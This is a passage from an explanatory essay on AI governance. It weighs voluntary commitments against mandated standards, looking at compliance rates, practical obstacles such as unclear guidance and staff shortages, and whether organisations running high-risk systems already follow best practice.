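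In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article by the news site Transformer, supporters of voluntary commitments called them a good first step because they are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers try out ideas. The site also pointed out that no binding US rules ensured that companies would follow through. The outside auditors promised under the 2026 White House accord could check what companies don't publish, but the public will benefit only if it learns what the auditors find.

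An average of 52% isn't obviously worse than compliance with a weak mandate. Few employers have published the audits that New York City's hiring law requires, though many may be exempt. A famous company that makes a public promise to the president may be under more pressure than an employer facing a small fine from a city that rarely looks for violations.

### Obstacles to compliance

Organisations that agree with a standard may still not know how to follow it. Steve Nuttall, a director at Fifth Quadrant, told Western Independent that businesses may struggle to turn broad ethical principles into practice. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, found that businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, wanted practical guidance but often had to improvise. In 2025 it helped the National AI Centre produce six essential practices, with templates for an AI policy and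 a register of systems.

The accounts from public services and finance describe individual cases: the US Department of Agriculture has too few staff for human oversight, banks have no specific guidance on AI agents, and an immigration agency leaves the testing of its face-matching app to another agency. These accounts don't show which obstacle is most common, or whether electricity and water companies have the same problems.

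The obstacles need different remedies. A law can require vendors to hand over test results, and a regulator can clarify a vague standard. But a legal duty doesn't provide the staff to carry it out, so an agency short of caseworkers would also need more money.

### Whether the riskiest uses are already covered

Opponents of a mandate can reply that a low average doesn't matter if the organisations with the most dangerous systems already follow a voluntary standard. A shop that uses AI to write advertisements doesn't need a full programme of tests. Suppose 29 of 100 organisations follow the recommended practices and ten of the 100 run high-risk systems. The 29 could include anywhere from none to all of those ten. If adoption had nothing to do with risk, the 29 would include about three.

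The reply is fairly convincing for the accuracy of credit models at large banks. These banks lose money when a model misjudges borrowers, and American supervisors spent years pressing them to validate their models. It is less convincing where the harm falls on someone else. The US tax agency was missing test records for high-impact systems, and the Dutch tax authority used nationality in its risk model for years. If the reply were generally true, large public bodies like these should already have been careful.

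Even Australian organisations in the "leading" group had adopted an average of only 28 of the 38 practices in 2024, according to Fifth Quadrant. The practices they had not adopted may have been irrelevant to their systems, or may have included the most important tests. A better survey would ask each organisation to name its most dangerous AI system and produce the latest test results for it. If most banks could do this and most benefits agencies could not, that would be a good reason to mandate standards for the agencies first.
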